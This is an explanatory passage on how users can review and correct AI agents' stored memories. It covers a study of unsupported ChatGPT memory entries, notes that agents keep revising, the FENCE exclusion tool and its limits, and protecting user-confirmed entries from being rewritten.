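Whether a person can keep up with an agent's writing depends on what it writes. The 2,050 ChatGPT memories in Dash's study came from 65 people, and a person could read their share of about 32 in a few minutes. The researchers' model rated 5% of the entries as weakly supported by the user's history and 4% as unsupported, so an average user would find about three doubtful entries. One doubtful entry, "User likes Nirvana", came from a request for similar bands. Some of the others were probably sound, because they may have come from uploaded files that the model couldn't access.

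Notes are much harder for a person to keep track of when the agent revises them after every task. In the puzzle experiments, the model updated its memory 400 times, and checking a note after the first update revealed little about its wording after the last. ChatGPT's summary also changes continually, so a user's approval today doesn't cover next month's version.

Standing rules can reduce the amount to review. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, which lets users choose from 15 kinds of information, such as health or finances, and keeps any conversation containing them out of memory. Twelve of the study's 15 participants found its behaviour easier to understand than that of the ordinary controls. But a rule that excludes health would also exclude a peanut allergy, and because FENCE excludes whole conversations, it can lose unrelated facts too. It also can't distinguish true claims from false ones,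 so a mistaken note about a user's job would still be stored unless the user had excluded that subject.

Once a user has corrected a memory entry, the system should avoid making them correct it again. It can mark the entry as confirmed by the user and prevent automatic consolidation from rewriting it. If later evidence conflicts with the entry, the agent should ask the user about it, because their circumstances may have changed.
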